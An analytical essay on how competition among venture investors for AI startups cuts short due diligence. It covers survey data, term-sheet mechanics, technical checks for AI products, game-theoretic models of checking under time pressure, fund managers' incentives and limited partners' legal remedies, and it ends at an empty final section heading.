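# How competitive funding rounds shorten investors' due diligence on AI startups

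## What due diligence is and where a competitive round cuts it short

Due diligence is the checking an investor does on a company before investing in it. In venture capital, the business of buying shares in young private companies, these checks cover the founders, the market, the accounts, the contracts and the product. Technical due diligence checks whether the product or model works as claimed and who owns it.

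Investors do not always control how long they can spend on due diligence. In a competitive round, several investors try to invest in the same startup and the founders can choose among them, so an investor who asks for three more weeks may lose the deal to a rival. Competitive rounds are most common in a hot market, meaning a period or sector with unusually many deals and a lot of capital available to fund them.

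### How a venture fund invests

Most of a venture fund's money comes from outside investors, called limited partners. They are typically pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals, according to the law firm LegalVision. The general partner manages the fund and picks the companies. A partnership agreement governs how the general partner may call for the money the limited partners have promised and how the two sides split the profits, according to *Starting a Private Fund*, by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. AngelList, a platform for startup investing, writes that funds expect some of their companies to fail and hope for a few big winners, usually over six to ten years.

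Startups raise money in rounds, usually named seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Each priced round puts a valuation on the company, and the rise in valuation from one round to the next is called the valuation step-up. One investor, the lead, sets the terms of the round. At Series A, the lead generally wants 20% of the company, according to the *Series A Term Sheet Template* that the startup accelerator Y Combinator wrote for founders.

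The other investors invest on the lead's terms and expect the lead to have done most of the checking. Relying on another investor's reputation or presence instead of doing one's own checks is called proxy due diligence. It saves effort, provided the lead actually did the checks.

*How do venture capitalists make decisions* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual route to a deal. Someone at the venture firm finds a company, likes it and meets its management. If still interested, that person brings the company to the other partners. The firm then starts formal due diligence, which includes more calls to references, an analysis of the industry and a comparison with similar companies. A company that passes receives a term sheet, a mostly non-binding offer that sets out the amount, price and rights of the proposed investment. If the founders accept, lawyers draft the contracts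 and the deal closes.

Few companies reach due diligence. For every deal it closed, the average firm considered 101 companies, met the managers of 28, reviewed 10 with its partners, carried out due diligence on 4.8, and offered 1.7 term sheets. Roughly four in ten offers therefore did not lead to a deal, and one reason is that other firms can make competing offers.

### How much checking investors report

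Those figures come from a survey of 885 investors at 681 venture firms, who answered between November 2015 and March 2016. It is still the usual baseline for how long due diligence takes. The average deal took 83 days to close, and over that period the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. The same investors reported a working week of 55 hours, which makes 118 hours a little over two weeks of one person's time. The averages differ a good deal by type of firm:

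| Venture firms | Hours of due diligence | Days to close | References called |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 118 | 83 | 10 |
| Early-stage only | 81 | 73 | 8 |
| Late-stage only | 184 | 106 | 13 |
| Software and IT only | 76 | 59 | 10 |
| Healthcare only | 120 | 98 | 11 |
| California | 81 | 65 | 11 |
| Rest of the US | 129 | 83 | 11 |
| Outside the US | 132 | 96 | 9 |

Californian firms spent 81 hours on due diligence per deal, 37% less than the 129 hours spent by firms in the rest of the US, though they called just as many references. Competition among the many venture firms in Silicon Valley may explain some of the gap. But Gompers and colleagues compare simple averages, and software investors do less due diligence than healthcare investors wherever they are, so part of the gap may come from the industries Californian firms invest in. Californian firms also met the managers of 46 companies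 for each deal they closed, against 22 elsewhere in the US, and may have learned things in those meetings that they did not count as due diligence.

Late-stage firms offered 2.3 term sheets per closed deal, compared with 1.5 for early-stage firms, which Gompers and colleagues take as a sign of greater competition for late-stage deals. Yet the late-stage firms spent more than twice as many hours on due diligence. A company with years of accounts and customers has more to check, and that seems to outweigh the pressure from rivals, at least when comparing stages.

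The baseline may be inaccurate because investors estimated their own hours, only 433 firms answered that question, and the sample probably leans towards successful firms. The answers also predate the generative AI boom by years. In follow-up interviews, investors said market cycles had only a modest effect on their decisions, although phone location data show that time spent on due diligence falls in hot markets.

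### Where a rival can still take the deal

In the sequence above, formal due diligence comes before the term sheet, and founders are free to go elsewhere until they sign one. Most American venture lawyers start from model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls these contracts the industry benchmark. Under NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020), the offer is "not a commitment to invest", and closing depends on satisfactory financial and legal due diligence. But as soon as the founders sign, a no-shop clause binds the startup and begins the exclusivity period, during which it may not seek other offers.

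The model leaves the number of days blank. *Are Term Sheets Really Nonbinding* (2023), a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, describes about 30 days as typical, while the legal blog Startup Company Lawyer reports that funds may insist on 45 to 60 days to finish their checks and the paperwork. The blog adds that both the length of the clause and its inclusion are negotiable, so founders with several offers can presumably negotiate a shorter protected period.

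All this suggests an obvious objection to the idea that competition reduces checking. Why not sign fast, lock out the rivals, and do the checking afterwards with the right to walk away? To some extent investors do exactly that. TDK Ventures' *Doing Diligence Well in Venture Investing* (2024), a report from the investment arm of the electronics company TDK, describes a quick look before the term sheet, enough to settle a valuation and basic terms, and a more thorough confirmation after it. In a competitive situation, investors may push more of the work into the second phase. SaaStr's *What methods do VCs use for performing due diligence*, advice from a site for software founders, goes further and places more of the checking after the term sheet even in ordinary seed and Series A deals. (Europe is different: investors there typically finish legal and financial checks before they make an offer,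 writes Neumann, in *What Happens After You Sign a Term Sheet*.)

The late checks can also change the deal. *Anatomy of a Term Sheet*, by the lawyers Hron and Fox (2019), says that a discovery during due diligence is a legitimate reason to depart from the agreed terms.

The checks made after signing, however, are largely different from those made before it. Y Combinator's *YC's Series A Diligence Checklist* sets out what a startup must have ready at that point: board minutes, lists of shareholders, financial statements, patents and their assignments, licences, large contracts, employment agreements, and correspondence about lawsuits. An investor could learn from these documents who owns the technology, but not whether a model gives correct answers.

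Attitudes have also changed by then, since the partners have decided to invest and made an offer in the firm's name. Y Combinator uses the term "re-trading" for deviating from anything the term sheet explicitly covers, and it tells founders that the goal is to close fast and get back to work. An investor who finds in week three that the accuracy figures don't hold up is legally free to withdraw, but it is much less clear how often investors do.

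### The pre-emptive round

Investors can start competing for a startup before it begins fundraising. In a pre-emptive round, an investor makes the company an unsolicited offer. Harris (2019), who ran Y Combinator's programme for companies raising a Series A, writes in *A Guide to Preemptive Funding Offers* that the investor usually expects the founder to start fundraising soon and wants to get ahead of the process. Sometimes the investor sends a term sheet without the founder having to build a slide deck or pitch the full partnership. In other cases the investor only hints at an offer, and the founder ends up in talks with a single bidder on that bidder's timetable.

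Pre-emption can remove almost all of the first phase of checking. Gompers and colleagues note that firms occasionally send pre-emptive term sheets before any formal due diligence to lock up a deal.

Some investors who make pre-emptive offers already know the company. Harris observed that the founders most likely to receive these offers had been meeting a small group of investors regularly, so the bidder may have watched the company for a year. TDK Ventures says it can go from a first meeting to a confirmed investment in ten days, and credits such speed to prior knowledge of an industry. But an investor can get to know a founder through regular meetings without ever testing the software. Harris advises founders to keep investors interested in those meetings without letting them gather enough information for a full decision.

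How common pre-emptive rounds are depends on the market. In 2020 and 2021, rounds often came together within days or even hours of first interest, according to *Stop trying to get preempted*, advice from the venture firm a16z crypto. It adds that the practice has since become rare after Series A, except in a few areas. AI appears to be one of those areas. Investors pre-empted all four rounds of Decagon, which makes AI customer-service software, according to TBPN Digest's *VCs Scramble for Hot AI Startups* (2025).

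### What a technical check of an AI company should test

Anyone who uses an ordinary software product for long enough will find most of its faults, but an AI product can do very well in a demonstration and then fail on the next customer's data. The first thing to test is therefore its performance on examples the company did not choose. *AI Technical Due Diligence* (2025), from the consultancy Probable Devs, advises investors to ask for results on held-out data (data not used in training), results from live use, and a comparison with simple methods. The comparison matters because a high accuracy figure can be misleading. If 5% of payments are fraudulent, a program that labels every payment honest is right 95% of the time, so a startup's claim of 95% accuracy does not show that its product can detect fraud.

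Even a test on held-out data can mislead if the inputs give away the answer, a problem called data leakage. *Dear Advisor*, a guide for founders facing such a check, gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from patients' records, which include referrals to the specialist who treats it. The model will score very well because a doctor has already suspected the disease, but it will be far less useful for patients whom nobody has referred. To catch this, an investor needs someone to go through the inputs one at a time or, better, fresh data from a customer. Kukuyeva (2026), in *From Pitch to Paycheck*, describes a test closer to the customer's experience, which is to try to obtain the value the startup promises, from start to finish, in a common use case.

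Due diligence also covers how much of the work is done by software and how much by people. *Dear Advisor* has founders explain what happens automatically and where a human is in the loop. Human review is often sensible, and in medicine or law customers may insist on it. But a service that depends on hidden workers typing answers has the costs of an outsourcing firm, and its founders may be selling it to investors at the price of a software company. False or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI are known as AI washing, and some AI companies have collapsed or ended up in court after making them. Payroll records, contractor invoices and system logs are better evidence of who does the work than a product demonstration, where the output looks the same either way.

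Many AI startups build on another company's model, so investors want to know what happens if that supplier raises its price, withdraws the model or launches a competing product. *Due diligence for AI startups*, written by technical auditors at madewithlove, adds questions about which private data the startup sends to third parties, whether its choice of suppliers meets its customers' legal obligations, and whether anyone gets an alert when the bill rises sharply.

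The legal half of technical due diligence is checking that the startup has the rights to its data and code. A contractor who wrote part of the code may still own it, and a licence to use data for research may not cover a commercial model. Y Combinator's checklist includes assignments, licences and consulting contracts, which cover much of this, so these legal checks are the part of technical due diligence that investors are most likely to still do in a rushed round.

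AI Funding Glossary's *What Is Venture Capital Due Diligence for AI Startups*, an anonymous reference page, lists computing costs among the extra things to evaluate in an AI company. Conventional software costs little to serve to one more user, but every request to an AI model incurs a computing cost. If a customer pays $100 a month and sends requests that cost the startup $120, signing up a thousand more like that makes growth look strong while adding $20,000 a month to the losses. An average across all customers can hide this problem, so the investor needs the cost per customer, including heavy users.

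Due diligence also covers the quality of revenue, though this is as much a financial check as a technical one. Startups often report annual recurring revenue, which is subscription revenue expressed as a yearly rate. A company that took in $100,000 last month can report $1.2 million, even if half of the money came from three-month trials that nobody will renew. Investors can catch this by reading the contracts and calling customers. According to TDK Ventures, thorough due diligence might involve dozens of calls to current, potential and former customers. Former customers are probably the most informative about a product that demonstrates well but disappoints in use.

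### How long the checks take and which go first

Timings for individual checks are scarce. Hussain's *Technical Due Diligence Checklist for Startup Investors* offers an independent engineering review in one to two weeks for a fixed $1,250. That is one seller's advertised timing, not an industry average, but the order of magnitude is plausible, and it is longer than a round that comes together in days.

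Software may be shortening some of these times. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes a platform, built by a partner at the venture firm SMRK, on which ten AI agents verify founders' claims and look for risks, reducing hours of work to ten minutes. If such tools spread, hours spent will become a worse measure of how well an investor has checked a startup, and the 2015–16 baseline will soon be out of date. But most of the documents in due diligence still come from the startup itself, as TDK Ventures points out, and reading them faster helps only if they are true.

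The evidence on which checks investors drop first when time is short comes from practitioners' recollections. TDK Ventures reports that in the rush of 2021, investors skipped background checks on founders and legal opinions on a startup's governance and share ownership, often assuming that someone else had already looked. SaaStr describes investors reducing their checks more than skipping them. Before a seed or Series A term sheet, it says, an investor often makes just two or three customer calls, gives the finances a cursory review and asks a mutual contact or two about the founders.

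Neither account includes technical tests in its order of steps. Early-stage investors may never have planned a detailed technical review, since TDK Ventures associates such reviews, by in-house experts or hired specialists, with later-stage deals. Also, 47% of firms in the survey named the team as the most important factor in choosing a company, while 13% named the product. Some technical checking of young AI companies would therefore be thin even without a rival bidder. A rival removes the spare week in which an investor with doubts might have hired an engineer.

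## Theory: why an investor checks less when rivals may take the deal

Giving up that week can be sensible, even for an investor who knows the startup may be worthless. Checking prevents bad investments, but a good company may sign with someone else in the meantime. Which matters more depends largely on how good the company looks before anyone has checked it.

### A worked example

Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of success, in which case each dollar invested brings a net gain of $20, and an 80% chance of failure, in which case the investor loses the dollar. On average, investing at once is worth

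0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = $3.20 per dollar.

Now suppose a perfect check would reveal whether the company is good. The investor would then put money in only if it is, so checking first is worth 0.2 × 20 = $4 on average. The check adds 80 cents by preventing that much expected loss. But if there is a chance q that a rival closes the deal during the check, the value of checking first falls to 4(1 − q). This exceeds the $3.20 from investing without checking only if q is below 20%.

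So a one-in-four chance of losing the deal makes even a free, perfect check a bad idea, although four out of five such companies fail. This is because a bad company costs the investor $1, while missing a good one costs $20. In general, if the chance of success is p and the gain is G, a free, perfect check pays when q, the chance of losing the deal, is below (1 − p)/(pG). The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

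| Assumptions | Investing at once | Investing after the check, if no rival gets there first | Highest risk of losing the deal at which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 20, perfect check | 3.2 | 4.0 | 20% |
| Gain of 20, check catches half the bad companies | 3.2 | 3.6 | 11% |
| Gain of 20, check catches every bad company but also rejects one good company in ten | 3.2 | 3.6 | 11% |
| Gain of 20, chance of success 40%, perfect check | 7.4 | 8.0 | 7.5% |
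| Gain of 4, perfect check | 0 | 0.8 | Any risk short of certainty |

Real checks are imperfect, which makes waiting harder to justify. If the check catches only half the bad companies, it is worth 3.6(1 − q), and the investor should skip it once the risk of losing the deal passes 11%. Wrongly rejecting one good company in ten does as much damage as letting half the bad ones through. *Due Diligence Failure as a Signal Detection Problem*, an article about this trade-off in corporate acquisitions in the management journal *Strategic Organization*, proposes that the relative weight buyers give to the two errors affects how they use what they find. A venture investor who mostly fears missing the next big winner will probably explain away a worrying test result.

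If the gain is 4 instead of 20, investing at once earns nothing on average, so the investor loses nothing by waiting and a perfect check is always worthwhile. Competition therefore gives investors a reason to skip checks only on companies that already look like bargains. With a gain of 20, the expected profit of $3.20 per dollar is far more than most funds earn across a portfolio, so that example describes a deal the investor finds unusually promising, and the case for checking an ordinary deal is much stronger.

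How long an investor can spend on a check depends on how quickly rivals close deals. If rivals close such deals at a steady rate of one per 63 days, the chance that one of them does so within two weeks is 1 − e^(−14/63), or about 20%, so a perfect two-week check only just breaks even. The check that catches half the bad companies would have to take about seven days or less. If rivals close one deal a week, even the perfect check has to be finished in about a day and a half, which is too short for an outside engineering review.

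### Price, risk and the size of the investment

The example treats the price as fixed, but competition usually raises it. If rival bids double the startup's valuation, the investor's dollar buys half as many shares, so a success brings a net gain of $9.50 instead of $20. Investing at once is then worth $1.10, a perfect check is worth 1.9(1 − q), and the investor should check unless the risk of losing the deal is above 42%. A bidding war therefore leaves less time to check, but it also makes a mistake more expensive, which is a reason to check more. Investors who respond to the shorter time but not to the higher price check too little even by their own standards.

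A risk-averse investor also has more reason to check. The investor in the example cares only about the average return, despite an 80% chance of losing everything. That is reasonable for a fund with many small investments, but much less so for one with a few large ones. Whether the person deciding is affected by the loss at all depends on fund managers' pay and legal liability. The investor may also have other uses for the money. If another good startup is available next month, the investor loses less by missing this one than in the example.

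Finally, the investor in the example can invest only a fixed amount or nothing, while a real investor who has doubts can write a smaller cheque. *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024) models investors who choose both how much to learn and how much to invest. But lead investors have less room to reduce their investment, because they generally want a fifth of the company.

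### Rivals who speed each other up

The risk of losing the deal, which the example takes as given, depends in practice on how quickly other investors move, and they face the same choice. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models this for firms racing to exploit a trading opportunity that disappears once enough of them have used it. Each firm decides in advance whether to check every trade. The check screens out bad trades but takes a fixed time, so a firm that checks has to find the opportunity earlier to use it before it disappears.

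Suppose an investor takes 30 days on average to find the startup from the worked example, with the same chance of finding it on any day, and a perfect check takes 14 days. If the deal stays open for 60 days, checking reduces the chance of getting it by about 9%, well under the 20% limit. If it stays open for only 30 days, checking reduces the chance by about 35%, and the investor does better to skip the check. The switching point is about 41 days. Bouvard and Lee prove that there is always a single switching point, and that it moves towards less checking as the opportunity looks more attractive.

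They also find that the size of the stakes does not by itself change how much an investor checks. If every gain and loss is ten times larger, the benefit of checking and the cost of delay both grow tenfold. Under time pressure alone, a $100 million round would therefore get no more careful treatment than a $10 million one, though it may for other reasons.

More worryingly, firms that skip the check give others a reason to skip it too. They use up opportunities faster because they act sooner and turn nothing down, which leaves everyone else less time. For moderately attractive opportunities there are two stable outcomes, one in which every firm checks and one in which none does. All the firms would be better off in the first, but a firm that starts checking alone loses trades to the others. Bouvard and Lee favour mandatory standards for checking over rules on how much capital firms hold, because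 the failure comes from the race and not from firms passing losses to someone else.

The theory also implies that as time pressure grows, firms respond less to how risky an opportunity is and more to how attractive the market looks in general. In AI deals, they may therefore do the least checking on the products they understand least. Faster checking may not help, because the incentive to check depends on how long a check takes relative to how quickly rivals act. If software cuts a two-week review to one week and rivals also find and close deals twice as fast, that incentive stays the same.

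The model fits startups imperfectly. In it, each firm checks whether a trade suits its own existing risks, so a trade that is bad for one firm may be good for the next. An AI model that gives wrong answers, however, is bad for every investor. Time pressure from rivals works the same way in both cases, but if all investors want to know the same fact, each can also learn something from what the others do.

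### Offers with short deadlines

A deadline is the extreme case of time pressure. If founders want a decision by Friday and a proper check takes two weeks, an investor who insists on the check will lose the deal. The investor can only invest unchecked or walk away. In the worked example, the investor would invest unchecked, since $3.20 is better than nothing. If the gain were less than 4, the investor would walk away.

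This means a short deadline suits founders whose company looks very good from the outside but may backfire for others. In Bouvard and Lee's model, shortening the deadline makes checking less attractive only until the deadline equals the time a check takes. At that point, a firm that checks has no chance of winning the deal, so cutting the deadline further hurts only firms that skip the check. Cutting the deadline from three weeks to one could therefore eliminate a two-week technical review, while cutting it from three days to one would change little because no firm would have run the review anyway.

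Investors set deadlines as well. If one sends a term sheet that expires in 48 hours, the founders have to decide before other investors have finished their checks. Those investors can either make an offer without finishing them or drop out. They can't tell whether the first investor has spent a year getting to know the company or is guessing.

### The winner's curse

When several bidders compete for something worth about the same to all of them, the winner is often the one who overestimated its value most. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gives investors a reason to be careful that the worked example leaves out, because the startups still available may be the ones that better-informed rivals turned down. Suppose careful investors have already taken four out of five of the good companies in the example and none of the bad ones. Then only one in 21 of the remaining companies is good,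 and investing in them unchecked has an expected value of zero.

*Due Diligence in Common Value Auctions* (Cusumano and Pieroth, 2024) shows why investors may not check more when they have well-informed rivals. In its model, several buyers bid for a company that is worth the same to all of them, and each can pay to learn that value before bidding. If only one buyer pays, that buyer can bid low and make a profit. If two pay, they bid against each other until the price equals the true value, and both have wasted the cost of the check. A buyer who expects a rival to check therefore prefers not to. The model always has an equilibrium in which exactly one buyer checks and the rest either stay out or bid cautiously.

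This reason for skipping due diligence is separate from the fear of being too slow, and it would apply even if checks took no time. It also bears more on whether the price is good than on whether the product is bad. The uninformed buyers in the model know they are uninformed and bid less, so investors who bid high in a hot AI round without checking are not following this strategy.

Cusumano and Pieroth then let the winning bidder check after the seller has accepted the offer, with the right to withdraw but not to renegotiate. The winner pays for a check only if it bid above a certain threshold, because a low bidder runs little risk of having overpaid. When the possible gains and losses are large enough, sellers do best by allowing this check, since buyers bid more if they can still withdraw. Sellers are also more inclined to allow it when there are more bidders. Competition in this model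 therefore moves due diligence to the period after the offer, much as some venture investors leave most of their checks for the exclusivity period.

But a right to withdraw makes an offer less valuable to the seller, so a buyer can compete by giving it up. For example, a company might be worth nothing to its present owner and anything from minus $50 million to $150 million to a buyer, with every figure equally likely. One buyer offers $60 million subject to a check. The deal goes through only if the company is worth more than that, which happens 45% of the time, so the offer is worth $27 million to the seller on average. A rival's unconditional offer of $30 million is therefore better for the seller, even though the price is half as high. Cusumano and Pieroth give the example of home buyers who waive their right to an inspection for this reason. A founder comparing term sheets has a similar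 reason to prefer an investor known for never backing out.

The model assumes that the seller doesn't know what buyers would conclude from the confidential information. This assumption matters a great deal for AI startups because founders often do know whether their demonstration is honest. Those with something to hide have an extra reason to prefer a buyer who won't check.

### Why checking falls in booms even without a race

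In a hot market, investors may check less because they believe that most companies are good, as well as because rivals may take the deal. In the worked example, when the chance of success is 20%, checking is worthwhile as long as the risk of losing the deal is below 20%. If the chance of success rises to 40%, that limit falls to 7.5%.

Economists have modeled this behavior in banks. In the model in *Bank Competition and Credit Standards* (Ruckes, 2004), banks screen borrowers most when economic prospects are middling. As the outlook improves, fewer borrowers are likely to default, so screening catches too few of them to be profitable. Banks then compete harder on price and lend to weaker borrowers. They tighten their standards when the outlook gets worse.

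Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, study how lending depends on what banks know about one another's customers. A bank has to worry that a better-informed rival has already rejected a new applicant. When banks differ less in what they know, they worry less about this and may lower their standards to win business. They then lend more, make worse loans and earn lower profits. The total benefit to the economy can still be higher because more borrowers get funded, although the risk of a financial crisis also rises. Similarly, funds that check startups less might do worse themselves but still finance some useful companies that a stricter process would have rejected.

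Lenders have a much stronger reason to check than venture investors, though, because their gains are small. Suppose a loan pays 10% interest with a 95% chance of repayment, and the lender otherwise loses everything. Lending at once earns 4.5 cents per dollar on average, and a perfect check raises that to 9.5 cents, so checking is worthwhile unless the risk of losing the borrower is above 53%. If competition can lower standards in banking, it should do so more easily in venture investing, where one success pays for twenty failures.

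### When fraud pays

Founders can change what investors see, which the models so far leave out. Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, study a market in which investors get a free but unreliable report on each firm and can pay to learn the truth. The manager of a bad firm can falsify the report, at some cost and risk.

When investors think good firms are rare, they check or reject everyone, so a bad firm gains nothing from a false report. When they are fairly optimistic, they fund firms with good reports without checking and check only those with poor ones, which gives every bad firm a reason to falsify its report. When they are extremely optimistic, they fund even firms with poor reports, so a bad firm can get funded without lying. Fraud is therefore most common when times are good, but not when they are at their best.

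Povel and colleagues compare this with the late 1990s. Investors were extremely enthusiastic about internet firms and a little more critical of telecoms firms, and the big accounting scandals, including WorldCom, Global Crossing and Qwest, happened in telecoms. The comparison fits the model, but it covers two industries in a single boom, and telecoms firms differed from internet firms in many other ways.

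The model also explains why scandals tend to cluster after a boom ends, without assuming that investors are foolish. Investors learn about a downturn with a delay, so for a while they still trust good reports as much as they did when most firms were sound, even though the share of bad firms and the number of false reports have already risen. They are then surprised by how much fraud is discovered.

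Making firms easier to check can lead to more false reporting. If investors use the easier checks mainly on firms with poor reports, a bad firm has more reason to falsify its report to avoid scrutiny. For example, an AI tool that quickly flags startups with weak revenue growth could encourage founders to inflate that figure.

In this model, investors have no rivals, because each firm meets one investor and has no time to find another. A fall in due diligence during a boom therefore doesn't by itself show that competition for deals was the cause. The model also leaves out the motive to seek a higher valuation, which matters in venture capital. A startup that is certain to get funded can still exaggerate its revenue or technology to raise its valuation, so the prediction that fraud disappears at the top of a boom probably doesn't apply to AI startups.

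### Herding

Investors also learn from one another's decisions. Suppose half of all companies are good and a quick check gives the right answer 70% of the time. Two respected funds have offered to invest in a startup, and a third investor assumes that their checks came out well. If the third investor runs the same check and gets a bad result, there is still a 70% chance that the company is good. An investor for whom a 70% chance is enough should therefore invest whatever the check shows, and so has no reason to run it.

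This is the logic behind proxy due diligence, and it is sound as long as the first two funds did their own checks independently. If they hurried because of each other, or each relied on the other, all three investors are acting on almost no information, and the third can't easily tell. A crowded round looks like strong evidence of quality, but its investors have the least time to check the company themselves.

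*Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) applies the idea to whole technologies. Investors in its model each have private information about a new technology of unknown quality, and they watch how much others invest. If the technology is poor but the early information happens to be unusually favourable, investment is high. Other investors take this as a sign that the technology is good and invest too, which starts a boom that ends in a bust, even though everyone behaves rationally. The model concerns investment across an economy, so it better explains why money pours into AI as a whole than why a particular fund skipped a particular test.

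### When buyers check too much

Some theory predicts too much checking rather than too little. In the model in *Due Diligence* (Daley, Geelen and Green, 2024), a seller accepts an offer, and the buyer can then gather information and decide when to complete the purchase. The buyer does "too much" due diligence, by an economically significant margin, compared with what would be best for society as a whole. Daley, Geelen and Green make this benchmark clear in their 2022 conference version. The seller can still be better off than if the buyer could not check at all.

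The likely reason is that the buyer pays only on completion. The buyer therefore benefits from postponing payment until its doubts are gone, even though the price is only a transfer between buyer and seller and the delay leaves them worse off overall. This fits the contract that Daley and colleagues find to be optimal, which combines a price due on completion with a payment the buyer owes whether or not the deal completes, similar to a deposit on a house or the break-up fee in a takeover.

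The result applies less strongly to startups because takeovers differ from venture deals in several ways. Fu and Taylor point out that venture investors do their due diligence before the price is final and put new money into the company in exchange for a minority stake. An acquirer buys the whole company from its present owners, so it bears the full loss from a mistake about the technology, whereas a venture investor shares that loss with others and has a portfolio to absorb it. Most importantly, the buyer in this model already has an accepted offer and can take its time, while a venture investor who has not yet signed a term sheet can lose the startup at any moment.

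The closest thing to that buyer is a venture investor during the exclusivity period. The theory suggests that checks in this period would be long and thorough, perhaps longer than founders would like. But the period is short, and founders may stop accepting offers from an investor that often withdraws.

Rivals also matter in takeovers. In a preliminary model by Calcagno, de Bodt and Demidova (2017), in *Takeover Duration and Negotiation Process*, a bidder learns more about a target the longer they negotiate, but other bidders may turn up in the meantime, which is good for the target and expensive for the original bidder. Completed deals provide some evidence too. Fu and Taylor report that Wangerin (2019), in *M&A Due Diligence, Post-Acquisition Performance, and Financial Reporting for Business Combinations*, measured due diligence by the time taken to reach and complete an acquisition, and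 found less of it under competitive pressure. So acquirers may check too much when they are the only bidder but still cut due diligence short when they have rivals.

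## Incentives and legal analysis: who gains from speed and who bears the losses

In most of these models, the investor who decides whether to do due diligence also bears the loss from a mistake. But in a venture fund, the general partner makes that decision while investing mostly the limited partners' money. The startup's employees and customers can also lose out, though they have no say in the decision.

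### How fund managers' pay affects checking

A general partner typically earns a yearly fee of about 2% of the money limited partners have committed, plus about 20% of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. On a $500 million fund, a 2% fee is $10 million a year, however carefully the firm checks its investments. Investing faster doesn't directly increase this fee, because the firm also earns it on money it hasn't yet invested, but a firm that invests a fund in two years instead of four can raise the next one sooner and collect fees on both.

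Larger funds also overextend their managers. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), a law review article on why venture investors do too little due diligence, draws on Cumming and MacIntosh's study of the dot-com boom. Cumming and MacIntosh argued that in a boom, the supply of money grows faster than the supply of experienced managers, so each manager handles more companies and puts less effort into each.

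Carried interest gives the general partner a share of the profits without a matching share of the losses. How much this distorts decisions depends on how the rest of the fund is doing. Suppose a fund puts $20 million into the startup from the worked example, which has a 20% chance of gaining $20 per dollar invested. If the fund's other investments are well in profit, a failure reduces the carried interest by $4 million. The general partner then bears a fifth of any loss and receives a fifth of any gain, so, as before, a perfect check is worthwhile if it carries up to a 20% risk of losing the deal.

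But a general partner has the least reason to be careful when the fund is behind. If the other investments have lost $50 million, the general partner earns no carried interest unless this startup succeeds. Losing another $20 million would not reduce that carried interest, so any risk of losing the deal is a reason to skip the check. The limited partners would still want the check unless the risk of losing the deal was above 24%.

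General partners also have reasons to be careful. They usually invest some of their own money, often 1% or 2% of the fund, and those with poor results struggle to raise another fund. Aran and Packin think that carried interest and the need to keep raising funds give managers a strong incentive to do as much due diligence as is good for the fund.

Very little checking may still be good for the fund, because a few winners earn most of the money. Aran and Packin cite data in which about 6% of venture investments produce 60% or more of the returns. A big success also gives a firm access to better startups afterwards, so a firm that misses a winner loses future deals too.

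Limited partners can easily see which famous companies a fund missed, but not whether it tested a company's product before investing. A manager raising money during an AI boom would probably rather explain why the fund invested in a leading AI company that later disappointed than why it invested in none. This motive is hard to measure, but it applies even to a manager who privately doubts the company.

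### What founders gain from a fast round

Founders get a higher price from competing investors and can return to work sooner if the round closes quickly. A short process also limits how many people see the company's code, customer list and accounts, including investors who may later fund a competitor. Even founders of sound companies therefore have reason to prefer an investor who asks for less information.

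Aran and Packin write that when capital is plentiful, investors compete less on price and more on being founder-friendly. Founders Fund, for example, advertises that it has never removed a founder. Asking for bank statements can damage an investor's relationship with a founder, while discussing the founder's vision helps build it, so investors spend their limited time on a company's potential and neglect signs of fraud.

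Aran and Packin distinguish the risk that an innovation fails, which venture investors have to accept, from the risk that a founder is lying, which they don't. In AI, the two can look alike from outside the company. A model that gives the right answer 70% of the time may be an honest early product, or its founder may be claiming 95%. An investor who treats every shortcoming as normal for a young company won't find out whether the founder is lying.

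### Why everyone may leave the checking to someone else

Following investors gain the most from proxy due diligence, and they are often right to use it. Suppose a lead invests $30 million in a round and four followers invest $5 million each. A technical review costs $200,000 and has a 3% chance of finding a fatal flaw. It would save each follower $150,000 on average, so none would pay for it alone. It would save the lead $900,000 on average, so the lead should pay for it, and the followers can reasonably rely on the result.

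Relying on the lead investor's review stops working if the lead skips it too, either because it fears losing the deal or because it assumes that investors in the previous round did one. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark, who coined the term "proxy due diligence", warned newcomers in 2016 against assuming that a startup with well-known investors must be good.

Aran and Packin call weak due diligence a collective action problem. All the investors would benefit if someone checked thoroughly, but whoever does so bears the whole burden, including any damage to their reputation among founders. Each investor therefore does better by moving fast and relying on the others to check.

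Aran and Packin argue that checks have become thinner, citing a finding that only about half of venture deals required a legal opinion, down from about three-quarters three years earlier. They also consider the 2015–16 survey's figure of ten reference calls per deal out of date. The size of the incentive problem is harder to establish than its existence, because most of this evidence comes from legal scholarship and press reports about the market around 2021, and investors may have tested a product even if they didn't require a legal opinion.

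### What limited partners can do in court

The threat of lawsuits mostly fails to make up for weak incentives. Most US venture funds are Delaware partnerships. Under Delaware law, a general partner owes the limited partners a duty of care unless the partnership agreement changes that duty, which it usually does. A typical clause excuses "honest mistakes of judgment" made in good faith, so in practice the limited partners have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A general partner who skipped a test that competitors also skip is probably safe from liability.

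Courts generally enforce clauses that waive duties owed to limited partners, because these partners are experienced investors who knew what they were signing. A partnership agreement cannot remove the obligation to deal in good faith, but Aran and Packin explain that limited partners cannot use that obligation to bring back duties they have expressly waived.

No contract can waive the federal law against securities fraud. A limited partner who sues under it must show that the manager intended to deceive investors, or in some courts was reckless, and must give detailed evidence at the start of the case. Many limited partners have also signed a statement that they did not rely on any promises outside the contract. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that statement alone can defeat a claim.

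Limited partners have a better chance in court when a manager broke a specific promise. Courts have found fund managers liable for claiming to do thorough independent checks and then doing cursory ones. Most of these cases involved hedge funds, including some that had invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Venture fund agreements rarely promise any particular check, and these rulings give managers good reason not to add such promises.

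### What employees, customers and other outsiders can do

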